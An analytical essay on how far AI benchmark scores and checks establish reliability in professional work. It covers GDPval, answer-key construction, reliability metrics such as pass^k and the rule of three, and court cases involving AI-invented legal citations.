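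Scores on GDPval have risen quickly. When it came out in September 2025, GPT-4o scored 12.4%, GPT-5 scored 38.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. These figures count ties as successes. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Arora. Perrett and colleagues cite 74.9%, which may be for another version of the model. Models have advanced a great deal since then.

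Mathematics and coding scores also rose steeply in this period, as we would expect if premise 3 were true. But the scores would also have risen together if developers had begun to train their models on professional tasks. The *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which an AI model wrote from one of Karpathy's talks, says that a model's skill at a task depends on how much its developers trained it for that task as well as on how verifiable the task is. GPT-4 may have become better at chess, for example, largely because its training data included much more chess.

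For a firm whose work closely resembles the GDPval tasks, it matters little whether a model's skill transferred from checkable tasks or came from practice on similar work. The source matters for unusual work, such as a contract under a new statute, because transferred skill would probably extend to it, but skill from practice on standard contracts might not.

GDPval also leaves out much of what makes professional work difficult. The Decoder notes that the models get a single attempt at each task, and that real work still needs human review and revision. Claude did especially well on formatting and GPT-5 was stronger on expertise and accuracy, so appearance probably explains some of the graders' preferences. A grader who compares two investment memos can see which is better argued, but not which investment will make money. GDPval is still much better evidence than a mathematics score for deciding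 whether to rely on a model, because it tests the kind of work that a professional would hand over.

### Building an answer key for professional work

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so developers who want to test or train models on thousands of professional tasks need something closer to an answer key. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates such tasks from public documents. An AI agent writes an analysis based on quoted passages, and a program checks the quotations and the arithmetic. A second agent, which gets the passages but not the analysis, must reach the same conclusions. If the analysis passes both checks, an agent then writes the question, along with a list of what a correct answer must contain and what makes an answer fail outright.

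One question is whether loans at SouthState, an American bank, had become riskier, given that its allowance for bad loans rose by 33% between December 2024 and June 2025. The reference answer is that the increase does not show this, because total lending grew by 39%, from $33.9 billion to $47.3 billion, and the allowance fell from 1.37% of loans to 1.31%. All six models in the test got this right, but each added a further claim. Three attributed the change in the allowance to the bank's acquisitions. The documents do not establish this, and the scoring list treats the claim as a reason to fail the whole answer. Some analysts would probably think that penalty too harsh.

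The system works fairly well. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds found that 93.5% of the 186 finance tasks they examined needed no substantive change. Nine of the 12 tasks with real problems had unfair scoring, for instance because the list rejected a reasonable alternative. Such faults were far more common before the system's own checks. At least 76.7% of the finished tasks had needed repairs, most often because the question and the scoring list did not match. Overly strict tests cause the same problem in coding benchmarks. The second agent's attempts exposed faults in 5.9% of the candidate finance tasks and 16.2% of the candidate law tasks, perhaps because legal sources leave more room for different conclusions.

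The six models passed between 19.4% and 66.4% of the finance tasks and between 22.5% and 66.0% of the law tasks. Claude Opus 5 came first in law but passed only 37.9% of the finance tasks. It passed 49.5% of the quantitative finance tasks but 18.9% of the qualitative ones, and the qualitative category was the weakest for four of the six models. This is consistent with verifier's law but doesn't prove it. The pass rates understate the quality of the answers, because an answer with a single wrong item fails. However, longer lists of items did not lower the pass rate much. Chen, Lyu and colleagues found that models failed mainly on judgments that change the conclusion, such as which definition of the data applies.

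VADE also provides some evidence of transfer within a profession. After the model Qwen3.5-27B was trained on successful answers to 400 of the finance tasks, its score on tasks it had not seen rose from 6.7% to 21.3%. On the separate Finance Agent Benchmark v2, its score rose from 29.6% to 51.9%.

The system can only generate questions that can be answered definitively from its documents. The bakery loan described earlier could not become a VADE task, because the hotel's finances and its bread contract are private. Similarly, the medical task categories include clinical trials and drug labels, but not the care of a particular patient.

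### When the answer key is wrong or undecidable

Experts can also write faulty answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check it with the help of AI models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Some revisions corrected only the explanation for an answer, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers.

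One of the wrong answers in the key concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the larger model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. The key put the rate below 100% because of tiny numerical differences in how the hardware runs the models. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, so a model that reasoned correctly would have lost the point.

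Such errors mostly lowered the models' scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues corrected. Some of that rise may be an artefact, since AI models helped to identify the faulty questions and propose corrections. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models. The corrections raised the scores of both the Qwen models and their competitors.

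Among the questions that failed the first check, the reviewers judged 38% of the answers in biology and medicine to be wrong, but in the humanities and social sciences they mostly could not decide. This was partly because they chose to attempt repairs only in fields where experts could reliably determine the correct answer, such as mathematics and biomedicine. Legal questions would probably raise the same difficulty, since competent lawyers can disagree about the answer even with all the relevant documents.

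### What people value but can't write down

A rubric can only reward qualities that someone has described. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much rubrics leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, with records of which texts people had chosen or rewarded. The law tasks included predicting whether the US patent office would grant an application and whether an agency would respond to a public comment on a proposed rule.

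For each task, they compared predictions from written criteria and automatic checks with those of a model that had also trained on the texts and the choices themselves. They scored each predictor by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a preferred text above a rejected one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

(AUC of the criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the trained model − 0.5)

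For example, the criteria predicted which jokes Reddit moderators would remove with an AUC of 0.904, against 0.923 for the trained model. Measured above the chance level of 0.5, the criteria captured 0.404/0.423, or about 96%, of the trained model's performance. This share is high partly because the moderators were enforcing published rules. The criteria captured at least 85% in law, code, mathematics and journalism, and 61% to 85% in peer review, fiction and humour.

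These results are encouraging for rubrics in law, but much less so for programs. Of the 940 automatic checks in the main analysis, 918 measured surface features such as length. Only 17 certified a stated property, such as passing a test, and all 17 were for code. Spangher and colleagues then built more checks of this kind wherever they could. In law and journalism, these new checks applied to fewer than a quarter of the texts and predicted people's choices no better than chance. Most public comments cite no legal authority, so they contain no citation for a program to look up.

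The study measures what people preferred, which may differ from what was correct, and it does not cover contracts, finance or medicine. Its results still suggest that a model trained only on written criteria might lose qualities that experts value but have not described, although Spangher and colleagues did not train one to test this. When the predictors ranked the same sets of texts, the text that the trained model ranked first tended to do well on the written criteria, but the text that ranked first on the criteria did less well in the trained model's ranking.

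Professionals don't always apply written criteria the same way. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied one written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Adding rules did not solve this, but having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement.

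## Why average accuracy is not reliability

Premise 4 is that the errors a model still makes are rare enough for the stakes. The usual evidence for this is average accuracy, but even an average of 98% does not show whether the model would get the same case right again, or how much harm its errors cause.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Aviation and nuclear engineers have measured reliability for decades. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) adapt these engineers' methods to AI agents, here meaning models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking system. They divide reliability into four dimensions. The table gives the main formula for each. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

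| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task turn out the same way each time? | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)² |
| Robustness | Does the agent cope with small changes, such as a reworded request? | Accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence show when it will fail? | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
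| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how badly? | 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation) |

In the consistency formula, p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose two agents both average 80% over 100 tasks. The steady agent always succeeds at the same 80 tasks and always fails at the other 20, so (2p − 1)² is 1 for every task and its consistency is 1. The erratic agent succeeds 80% of the time at every task, which gives (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. A firm with the steady agent can find the 20 tasks it fails and give them to a person. With the erratic agent there is no such list, and a successful trial run says little about the next one. (Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. With so few runs, luck makes an agent look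 steadier than it is, and the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average.)

In the predictability formula, c is the agent's stated confidence in a result, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.84, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. Another agent, also right 80% of the time, reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. It is less well calibrated, but it scores 0.98 and is much more useful because a user can check the results with low confidence.

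Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but treat safety as a separate constraint. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and does something catastrophic in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99, which would hardly stand out in an average. An agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, so the safety score alone can't distinguish the two. A comparison of agents therefore also needs the count of severe violations.

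### What 15 models showed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

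Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, while overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled technical faults such as timeouts well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. Calibration clearly improved, but on GAIA the newer models were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

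Safety results were better. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. But the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use these agents in finance.

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about reliability in general, and another AI model judged the violations. Developers have also released much stronger models since. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) gives a more favourable picture, in which the stronger of two models was mainly more consistent. It compares Luna and the stronger Sol at tracing the causes of software failures, with three tries at each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved on some tries and not others fell from 32–36% for Luna to 7–8% for Sol.

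This supports an objection that Rabanser and colleagues discuss, that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy is perfectly consistent, but reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks. Under their formula, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1 at 80% accuracy, but cannot fall below 0.96 at 99% accuracy. So the objection gets stronger as models improve, at least for consistency. It has less force for safety, because the errors in the remaining 1% of cases could still be the worst ones.

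### Succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Someone who relies on a model usually needs pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k equals p to the power k. A model that gets 95% of contracts right has a pass@10 of almost exactly 1 but a pass^10 of about 0.60. A lawyer who uses it for ten contracts therefore has about a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong.

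Researchers estimate pass^k from n trials with c successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate is unreliable when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. With nine successes in the ten trials, the estimate would have been 20%, and with ten it would have been 100%.

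The two measures can differ widely in practice. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate things like the stress in a bridge. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% when one success in three tries was enough and 77.1% when all three had to succeed. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time.

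Those tasks are difficult. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

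Some fall is expected even if errors are random, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The exam scores also do not estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less worrying for purely written work such as contracts. They do show that models that succeed at very hard problems can still fail at easy ones.

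### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model answers 300 test questions about drug doses without a single error. The hospital might conclude that the model does not make such errors, but the test supports a much weaker claim. The rule of three takes the earlier formula for the chance of passing n independent tests and uses it in reverse, to find the failure rate p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

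(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 error-free tests the upper limit is 3/300, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If it uses the model for 50,000 doses a year, that still allows up to about 500 errors a year. To claim fewer than one error in 100,000, it would need 300,000 error-free tests.

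Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only a risk above about 5%.

The rule depends on assumptions that AI tests often violate. The tests must be independent, but 300 questions about the same ten drugs may amount to little more than ten tests. The tests must also be a random sample of the cases the model will handle. The model must stay the same, so the count restarts with each update. If a developer fixes each failure and repeats the same 300 questions until the model passes them all, the rule does not apply to that result.

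The check must also detect every failure. When a study reports that a drug had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) similarly says that an estimate of a language model's reliability is only as good as the reference answers and inputs behind it.

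An error-free overall record can also hide how few cases came from one group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule works for subgroups of patients too. If only 30 of the 300 dose questions concern children, the upper limit on the error rate for children is about 10%.

Some statisticians object that the rule is too pessimistic for decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that it can mislead people comparing options. Suppose one model has made no errors in 100 tests and another has made 100 errors in 10,000. The rule gives the first an upper limit of 3%, while the second has an error rate of about 1%. A hospital that compared these two numbers would choose the second model, although the first may well be better. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*,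 recommend using everything already known about the risk, such as the record of similar systems, and considering the whole range of plausible rates. This is better for choosing between models, but the simple upper limit is still useful for showing that a clean record does not prove safety.

Another option is to avoid sampling. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. This can reveal gaps that a random sample would miss. However, the horizon can depend on the wording of the prompt. For one 14-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings. The approach suits tasks such as counting, where a tester can list every problem up to a given size, but nobody can list every possible contract of up to ten pages.

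### When the cases change

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a model is right on 98% of routine cases and 60% of rare ones. If a tenth of the cases are rare, its accuracy is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%

The same model would be only 79% accurate at a specialist clinic where half the cases are rare. This difference between the cases a model is tested on and the cases it is used for is called distribution shift. It is likely in professional work because people take difficult problems to specialists.

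Real differences between types of question can be even larger than in this example. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) includes questions from Taiwanese examinations in 148 subjects. One model scored 97% to 98% in clinical medicine but only 43% to 50% in a group of legal subjects that included tax law and civil procedure. An overall average would be of little use to a physician or a tax adviser.

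Publishing a score for each subject, as *OpenTWBench* does, solves part of the problem. A clinic that knows its mix of patients can then calculate the accuracy it should expect. But this works only for the types of case in the test, which will not include a new disease or a statute passed last month.

### What an error costs

Even a correct error rate for the right mix of cases doesn't measure how much the errors cost. The expected loss per case is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. A system that is 95% accurate and makes $100 errors would lose an average of $5 per case, while one that is 99.5% accurate and makes $50,000 errors would lose $250, fifty times as much. The statistical scripts described earlier, a few of which had errors in the billions, are an extreme case of this problem.

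The number of failures also depends on how often a system is used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates it by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At a million cases a year, an error rate of 0.5% means 5,000 errors. A large bank might set aside money to cover them. The calculation is less helpful when a single $50,000 error would bankrupt a small firm, or when an error kills a patient and no later gain makes up for the death.

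Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, measured the severity of errors directly. They gave 34 models 200 text-only multiple-choice questions on radiology. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could plausibly lead to serious harm or mismanagement. When the models received material from a single search of a medical reference site, they averaged 76.0% accuracy and chose a harmful answer 9.6% of the time. With a multi-step search, average accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the rate of harmful answers also rose, to 10.3%.

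That rise is small, and with no search the models did worse on both measures, with 73.5% accuracy and 12.0% harmful errors. They did best when given a short explanation from a clinician who already knew the correct answer, which raised accuracy to 94.1% and cut harmful errors to 2.6%. So accuracy is a reasonable rough guide to safety in this study, but a poor way to choose between systems with similar scores.

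### Errors that everyone shares

Expected loss also leaves out whether errors happen together. Suppose 1,000 clinics face the same unusual question in a year. If each clinic has its own doctor, and each doctor independently has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, about ten clinics will make the mistake, and almost certainly no more than 40. If all the clinics use one model that has a 1% chance of having learned the wrong answer, the expected number of errors is still ten, but most likely no clinic errs, and there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

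Comparing results between clinics may reveal an error that only a few of them make, but not one that they all make. Consistency makes this problem worse because the steady agent described above fails at the same 20 tasks wherever anyone uses it, while the erratic agent's failures are spread out.

Using several different models gives limited protection against errors because they often fail on the same questions. Wind and colleagues examined the 15 questions with the most harmful errors when the models had no outside material, and on each one between 53% and 97% of the models chose a harmful option. When groups of three models voted, all three chose the same wrong answer on about 6% of the questions. If each model erred independently on a quarter of the questions, which is close to the study's average, all three would be wrong on fewer than 2%. The study tested models that a hospital can run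 on its own computers, and the strongest commercial models may share fewer errors.

One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can fix them everywhere. *An AI Odyssey, Part 1* describes the Pentium bug of the 1990s, a flaw in a widely used processor that produced wrong results without warning. Engineers could define exactly which errors the flaw caused, but the paper points out that this is much harder for AI models because their behaviour is probabilistic. A developer who corrects one wrong answer about a drug cannot be sure the correction will hold for every way a physician might ask.

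### Comparison with human error

Probably the best reply to the arguments above is that human professionals make errors too. Few physicians could show 300,000 correct decisions in a row, and the food-safety inspectors mentioned earlier were not very consistent. If a model makes fewer and less serious errors than the person who would otherwise do the work, refusing to use it until it is nearly perfect will harm clients and patients, so the fair test is to compare the model with that person.

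People also make mistakes on simple tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tested people and models on where objects are in a scene. On questions such as which of two objects is closer, people were right 87.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions that depend on a distance limit, such as how many objects are near another one, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. The comparison is approximate because people and models answered different sets of questions, but it helps balance the results of Humanity's First Exam, which selected questions that models get wrong.

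*First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases in which a primary care doctor consults a specialist. Following the systems' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. Whether these results justify rejecting the systems depends on the standard used. By an absolute standard, they seem a strong reason not to use the worst ones. But physicians who had help from AI often left out valuable recommendations it had made and scored lower than many of the systems did alone, so a hospital that banned all of the systems because of the 24.6% figure might end up with worse advice.

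A fair comparison between a model and a professional should use the same cases and count the severity of errors as well as their number. The professional should also be the realistic alternative, which may be a tired junior doctor at night or, for someone who cannot afford a lawyer, no advice at all. The comparison should also account for shared errors. In *FlowBench*, when two people answered the same question, at least one was right 91% of the time, so asking a second person was often worthwhile. A second run of the same model may repeat the first run's mistake. A model could therefore outperform the average professional and still be a riskier choice for a whole country than for one clinic.

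### Withholding uncertain answers

A system does not have to answer every question, and can pass the cases it is least sure of to a person. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. If the 200 it passes on include 80 of the errors, the other 800 contain only 20, an error rate of 2.5%. If its confidence is uninformative, the 200 will include only about 20 errors, and the error rate on the rest will still be about 10%.

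The evidence is mixed on whether confidence can be used to screen out bad answers. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. On GAIA, most agents could improve their accuracy somewhat by withholding their less confident results. On τ-bench, for most agents this worked no better than withholding results at random. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how often a model repeated the same answer. When the model had no outside material, confidence averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for harmful ones, so a cut-off that stopped most harmful answers would also stop many correct ones.

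*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes a method that adjusts the cut-off during use and limits the error rate among released answers. Its main example is a hospital that updates its own small medical model every week. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and guideline citations.

For each question, the model generates five answers, and the share that agree with the most common one becomes a confidence score. The method tries 15 possible cut-offs for this score and keeps a tally of evidence for each, starting at 1. Whenever an answer meets a cut-off, the method multiplies that cut-off's tally by

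1 − λ(f − 0.05)

Here f is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes, and λ sets how strongly one result affects the tally. With λ at 0.5, a pass multiplies the tally by 1.025 and a failure multiplies it by 0.525. If exactly 5% of answers fail, these changes cancel out on average. If more than 5% fail, the tally tends to shrink. If a cut-off lets through answers of which more than 5% fail, its tally has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the hospital keeps watching, so reaching 20 is good evidence that a cut-off is safe.

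This takes 122 passes in a row, about twice the 60 that the rule of three requires for a 5% limit. In return, an occasional failure doesn't end the test, though it takes about 26 passes to make up, and the hospital can check the tally at any time. The full method requires a tally higher than 20 because it tests 15 cut-offs at once, and it adjusts λ as results come in. It then uses the most permissive cut-off that has reached the required tally, and it releases nothing until one does.

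Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the failure rate among released answers stays below 5% plus a margin that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. The proof assumes that failures become rarer as confidence rises and that the model does not change too quickly. In their experiments, which included medical, legal and financial questions, their method was the only one of ten that stayed within its limit and still released answers in every setting.

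The method needs the check's result for every answer, including those it withholds. A hospital that could run the check before releasing answers could block every one that failed, so the method is most useful when results arrive later. For a question such as whether to operate on a frail patient, a clear result may never arrive. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its model, more context can in principle remove all errors on some tasks, but a permanent gap remains on unverifiable tasks.

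Khosravi and Huo acknowledge that the guarantee covers only what the check measures. An answer can recommend a drug at a permitted dose, with no contraindication and a genuine citation, for a disease the patient does not have. The method counts that answer as a success, so the 5% limit does not restrict how often this happens.

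## Legal work and the limits of checking citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing statutes and earlier court decisions. A program can check whether a cited case exists, much as a unit test checks whether a function returns the right number. Most of a legal document is harder to check. Citations are therefore a good place to test premise 2 outside software, by asking how much a lawyer knows about an argument once its citations have passed this check.

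### Six questions about one citation

Suppose a café owner leaves a five-year lease after three years. The landlord lets the shop stand empty and sues for the remaining two years' rent. The owner's lawyer asks a model to draft a brief, the written argument that goes to the court. The draft argues that a landlord must look for a new tenant before claiming the rent, and quotes an appeal court's decision in *Marsh v. Dell* (a case invented for this example): "A landlord may not sit idle while the rent mounts up."

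| Question | Answer for the café's brief | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Yes | A program with a complete collection of decisions |
| Is the quotation accurate? | Yes, word for word | A program with the full text |
| Does the case support the point? | Perhaps: *Marsh* was about a flat, and this is a shop | Someone who reads the case and judges how far its reasoning extends |
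| Is it still good law in this jurisdiction? | Yes: it comes from the right state, and no court has overruled it | Mostly a citator, a database of how later courts treated each decision |
| Does the brief leave out contrary authority? | Yes: in 2021 the same court let a landlord leave a shop empty | A search can suggest cases, but a lawyer must decide whether they conflict |
| Is the argument sound? | No: the landlord took back the keys and agreed to end the lease | A lawyer who knows the facts |

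The brief would pass every check a program can do reliably, yet the owner could easily lose a case they should have won. The citator shows no warning about the 2021 decision because the judges never mentioned *Marsh* in it. The agreement about the keys is in the client's emails, which no legal database contains. By arguing over whether the landlord had to find a new tenant, the owner would also concede that they still owed rent, and give up their best point.

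Hicks, of the nonprofit Free Law Project, draws a similar line in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). A free lookup tool catches fake cases and a citator catches overturned ones, but catching a misstated case takes careful reading, and catching a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client. An AI model could do some of that reading, and might well notice that *Marsh* concerned a flat, but someone would still have to assess its answer. A lookup either finds the case or doesn't, though it can mislead because a real decision may be missing from the collection.

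### From Mata v. Avianca to 2,334 decisions

The best-known failure concerned the simplest of these questions. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline. As Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. The two lawyers produced copies of the opinions when the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, but ChatGPT had written those too. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, fined them $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

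*AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, though he makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed.

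The database listed 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026). The count had reached 2,334 by 23 November, when Robert (2026) profiled Charlotin in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most cases involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800, a little over a third.

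These figures undercount errors. They leave out fake citations that nobody noticed, those a judge ignored or dealt with in passing, and those in decisions Charlotin never found. Charlotin's database also covers only what reaches a court, which excludes most contracts and legal advice. Its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) keeps a separate list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

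Nor can the database yield an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Charlotin recorded 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026. If AI had helped with 10,000 filings in that quarter, the rate would be nearly 4%, and if it had helped with a million, about 0.04%. The number of recorded cases is roughly

filings written with AI × share with invented material × share that a court notices and Charlotin finds

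and only the product is known. It has been falling, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the first half or so of the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. He is probably right, since lawyers seem to be using AI more, not less. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But the same decline would appear if errors were becoming harder to notice.

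The database also contains mostly one kind of error, the invented case. In a copy of Charlotin's list from early 2026, 47 of the 50 decisions dated between 9 and 23 January involved invented cases, 16 involved real or supposed cases that the filing misrepresented, and two involved law that a later court had overturned. These proportions may reflect how often models make each error, but more likely courts notice invented cases most easily. A clerk who cannot find a case knows at once that something is wrong, but has to read a real case and understand the argument to see that the case doesn't support it.

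People can also cite an invented case without deciding to use an AI tool. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior English prosecutor who cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court. The reference apparently came from an AI response to an internet search.

### Three filings from 2026

In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, punished two lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens* for more than 24 fake citations and other misconduct (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*). The lawyers also misused real cases. For example, they attributed a quotation about frivolous lawsuits to a case about how to set lawyers' fees (LawNext, *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations*, 2026).

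Weeks later the same court dealt with briefs that cited only real authorities. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a man who had pleaded guilty to drug offences appealed against an increase in his sentence for leading others. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload the court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw. Howe spent six hours adding to the draft it produced and then filed it. He later did the same for a second brief.

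The main brief quoted the official commentary on sentencing and two earlier decisions, but none of the three quotations appears in its source. The brief also misstated both decisions. Howe wrote that the court reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. The court did cancel an increase in *United States v. Anthony*, but it did so because of how the lower court had counted, which was irrelevant to Farris. The brief quoted the *Anthony* court as saying there was no evidence that the defendant supervised anyone, though that defendant had admitted to being a supervisor.

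The judges' first clue was the name of the file, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then looked for the quotations and could not find them. Howe, who had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, admitted that he had not checked the draft properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him, and sent its opinion to the authorities that could discipline him. Farris now has to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

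A program that checked only whether the authorities existed would have passed Howe's briefs, but one that compared quotations with their sources would have caught all three. A program might also have caught the mistake about *Washington*, because courts usually state the outcome of an appeal plainly. Recognizing that *Anthony* was irrelevant would have required understanding why the court ruled as it did.

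Howe said he was unfamiliar with the tool, but Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm that advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI, had no such excuse. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings that misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code and contained several inaccurate citations, according to the Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. A senior partner apologised to the judge in a letter nine days later, Bloomberg Law reported in *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026).

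The firm required two training modules on AI, and its manual told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". In the letter, which Above the Law quotes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026), the partner admitted that lawyers had not followed the AI policy. A separate citation review then missed the errors. The firm made about 40 corrections to the motion and related papers. The errors included wrong page numbers and quotations that were not in the cases, and some were ordinary human mistakes. Lawyers at the opposing firm found the problem, as the ABA Journal notes in *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

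A Delaware case shows how someone can satisfy a check without fixing the problem it was meant to detect. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, the defendants told the court in January that the other side's brief contained made-up quotations and invented legal rules. The lawyer responsible admitted to using AI and filed a corrected version the next day. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that he had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. A program that looked only for false quotations would have passed the new brief. Brinsa adds that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the court made him pay $2,500 himself.

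These penalties are small compared with what clients can lose. In February 2026, New York judge Katherine Polk Failla ended a case because a lawyer kept answering requests for corrections with more fake citations, as Ars Technica reported in *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026).

### How often real law is the wrong law

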